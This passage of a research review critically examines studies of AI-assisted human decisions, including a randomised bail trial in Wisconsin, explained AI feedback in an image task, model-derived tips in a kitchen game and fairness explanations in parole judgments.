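In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training could direct judges to the more useful factors. This is a plausible use of a model's assessment, but they did not test such training, and the survey does not show that weighing these factors differently caused the difference in skill.

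### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly chose the cases in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and criminal history. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit, and the PSA came with a recommendation about which to choose.

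Random assignment makes it possible to compare error rates even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and an unknown number *q* in each would offend if released without a deposit. There are two kinds of error, releasing someone who offends and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended:

| | Without scores | With scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 25 | 28 |
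| Released and offended | 15 | 13 |
| Needless bail | 25 − (*q* − 15) = 40 − *q* | 28 − (*q* − 13) = 41 − *q* |
| All errors | 55 − *q* | 54 − *q* |

Neither total is known, because *q* is unknown. But *q* is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference is one fewer error with scores. If one kind of error matters more, researchers can give it more weight and make the same calculation.

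In the actual trial, the scores made no difference to the judge's error rate, although the recommendation had some influence on decisions. The judge agreed with it in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. No defendant received its decision automatically, so they could calculate only a range for the difference between its error rate and the judge's. In an earlier version of their paper, the judge required bail in 89 of the 943 cases without scores where the PSA would have recommended release. The PSA was right about all 89 if none of those defendants would have offended, and wrong about all 89 if every one would have. Using this group alone, the difference in error rates is uncertain by 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points. Adding the cases with scores narrows the range.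 Despite the remaining uncertainty, the team concluded that the PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail needlessly. A large language model would also have done worse.

These results conflict less with those of Kleinberg and Angelova than they seem to. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A tool this strict will recommend bail needlessly in many cases, even if it ranks defendants well. The other two teams compared judges and models at the same release rate, which removes that disadvantage. They also studied different tools and courts. A court deciding whether to adopt a particular recommendation needs a test like the one in Wisconsin, because it covers the strictness of the recommendation as well as the ranking behind it.

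### Does explained feedback teach people?

A model that can assess people's decisions might also help them make better ones. If it gives its answer after the person has decided, the person can compare that answer with their own and learn for next time. An explanation could make this easier by showing what the person missed.

Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, tested this with 573 online workers. Participants decided whether each of ten Google Street View pictures came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system that was right 88% of the time in testing. About half also saw a feature attribution that highlighted the relevant parts of the picture, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg. Participants never saw the true answer, so they did not get the outcome feedback that might make explanations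 more useful, according to the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues.

Participants got an average of 5.3 out of ten pictures right. The correlation between seeing explanations and the score was 0.068, which corresponds to about a quarter of a picture more. This difference could easily be due to chance. Förster and colleagues found signs of a benefit when they split the sample. Among the 340 people who had visited Germany or Israel, explanations had a direct effect on scores. Among the 233 who had visited neither, explanations made the feedback seem more informative, which in turn was associated with higher scores. But both effects on scores were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual.

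The clearer result is that explanations led people who had visited neither country to rate their learning higher, by making the feedback seem more informative. However, people's ratings of their learning were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.055).

The scores measure a little learning, because people judged each new picture before seeing the AI's answer to it. But the scores also include the first picture, which people judged before getting any feedback, and the study took about eight minutes. Förster and colleagues did not test people later without the AI, so their experiment does not show whether any improvement lasted.

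### Short tips from a model

A model can be used to find one change that would improve many decisions, instead of explaining each one. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested this with a computer game in which players manage a kitchen. Players try to finish four burgers as fast as possible by assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds. Leaving a worker idle is sometimes better than giving her a task she does slowly.

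The method produces a tip in three steps:

1. Record how people play without help.
2. Calculate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the best total result a player can still achieve after taking action *a* in situation *s*.
3. Go through possible tips of the form "if this is the situation, do that", and apply each one to the recorded games. Choose the tip with the highest average total of *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *a* is the tip's action if the tip applies and the player's own action otherwise.

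For example, suppose players often make a choice that leaves them needing at least 40 steps to finish, when another choice would let them finish in 37. A tip that corrects this saves 3 steps whenever the situation comes up. If it comes up in half of all games, the tip saves an average of 1.5 steps per game. A tip that changes a more common choice saves nothing if that choice doesn't add steps. This calculation assumes the tip does not greatly change which situations players meet.

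The researchers compared this tip with no tip, with the tip that experienced players most often recommended, and with a simpler algorithm's tip. That algorithm looked for frequent differences between people's play and perfect play, without accounting for which ones mattered. In one experiment, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the other, 1,011 people played two such rounds and then four without the chef.

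| | All three workers | Chef absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest possible steps | 20 | 34 |
| Average with the model's tip, last round | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Perfect last round with the model's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect last round in the other groups | 24–29% | Under 1% |

The model's tip led to significantly faster play than any of the alternatives in both experiments. The difference was greatest without the chef, where the model's tip was "Server should cook twice". This is the only way to reach the best possible time, although it seems wrong because the server cooks slowly. Experienced players had recommended that the server cook once. More people followed their advice, probably because it seemed more sensible, but it helped less. The simpler algorithm's tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, made people slower than no tip.

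Players followed the tips more as they gained experience, and Bastani and colleagues found that they also discovered good strategies their tip did not mention. This suggests they were learning about the game as well as obeying an instruction. But the tip stayed on the screen while the researchers measured its effect. To show lasting learning, the researchers would have had to remove the tip and test players again, preferably after a delay.

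The game was also unusually easy to analyse, because its rules are fixed and the researchers could calculate perfect play. A hospital has years of records but no such standard to compare decisions against. The records also have the selective labels problem, since they do not show what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. A tip based on a wrong estimate could lead everyone who follows it to make the same mistake.

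### When people dispute the standard

People disagree about what makes decisions fair, whereas in the kitchen everyone agrees that faster is better. Suppose a parole board considers two groups of 100 prisoners, and 30 in the first group and 50 in the second would reoffend if released. A board that could predict this perfectly would release 70 from the first group and 50 from the second. It would make no errors, but it would violate demographic parity, which requires equal release rates. To release 60 from each group, it would have to hold 10 people in the first group who would not reoffend and release 10 in the second who would.

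Another standard, equality of opportunity, requires only that people who deserve a favourable decision have the same chance of getting one in each group. The perfect board meets this standard. But critics can reply that the difference between 30 and 50 may itself result from unfair treatment, such as heavier policing of one group. People can use a model to measure how far decisions depart from each standard, but not to determine which standard is right.

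In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about an AI system's bias makes their own decisions fairer. They asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole in three conditions, in varying order. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness explanation, which was a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the bias. People in a pilot study helped design the chart, for example by asking for both the size and the direction of the bias.

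The researchers built the cases from real criminal records and assigned each record to Black and white men and women alike, so that no group was more likely to reoffend. They also simulated the AI, making its recommendations right half the time and using random numbers for the bias shown in the charts. The explanations therefore contained no useful information about any case or about a real model.

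The team measured fairness as the gap between each decision-maker's results for the two sexes and for the two ethnic groups, regardless of which group did better. They calculated these gaps for five measures, including accuracy and the share of people denied parole. Nearly all the gaps were significantly smaller with fairness explanations than when people decided alone, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

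However, the gaps would have shrunk even if the explanations had done nothing. Someone who decides 8 cases judges only 4 from each ethnic group, so one mistake changes the accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. With 32 cases, one mistake changes it by about 6. Large gaps are therefore common by chance when people judge few cases. The last column below shows the average gap expected from someone who has no bias at all and is right 60% of the time:

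| Condition | Cases | Accuracy gap by ethnicity | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With AI and fairness explanation | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

The observed gaps follow the chance figures closely and are slightly smaller throughout. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that the different numbers of cases would not matter, but judging by these figures, that difference could account for most or all of the improvement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the explanations made anyone fairer. Giving people the same number of cases in each condition would have avoided the problem. Recording which group each gap favoured would also have helped, because averaging across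 people would then cancel out chance gaps in opposite directions but preserve a shared bias against one group.

The team also reports that the accuracy of people's decisions to deny parole rose from 45% when they decided alone to 63% with fairness explanations. The 45% is puzzling because half of the prisoners went on to reoffend, so anyone who judges more than half of the cases correctly must also be right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is possible if a minority did very badly, but it fits poorly with 60% overall accuracy.

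The study had 48 people, each of whom took part in every condition, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference too small for the study to confirm or rule out. The clearest drawback was lower ease of use, which people rated 72.8 out of 100 with the AI alone and 65.2 with the explanations added.
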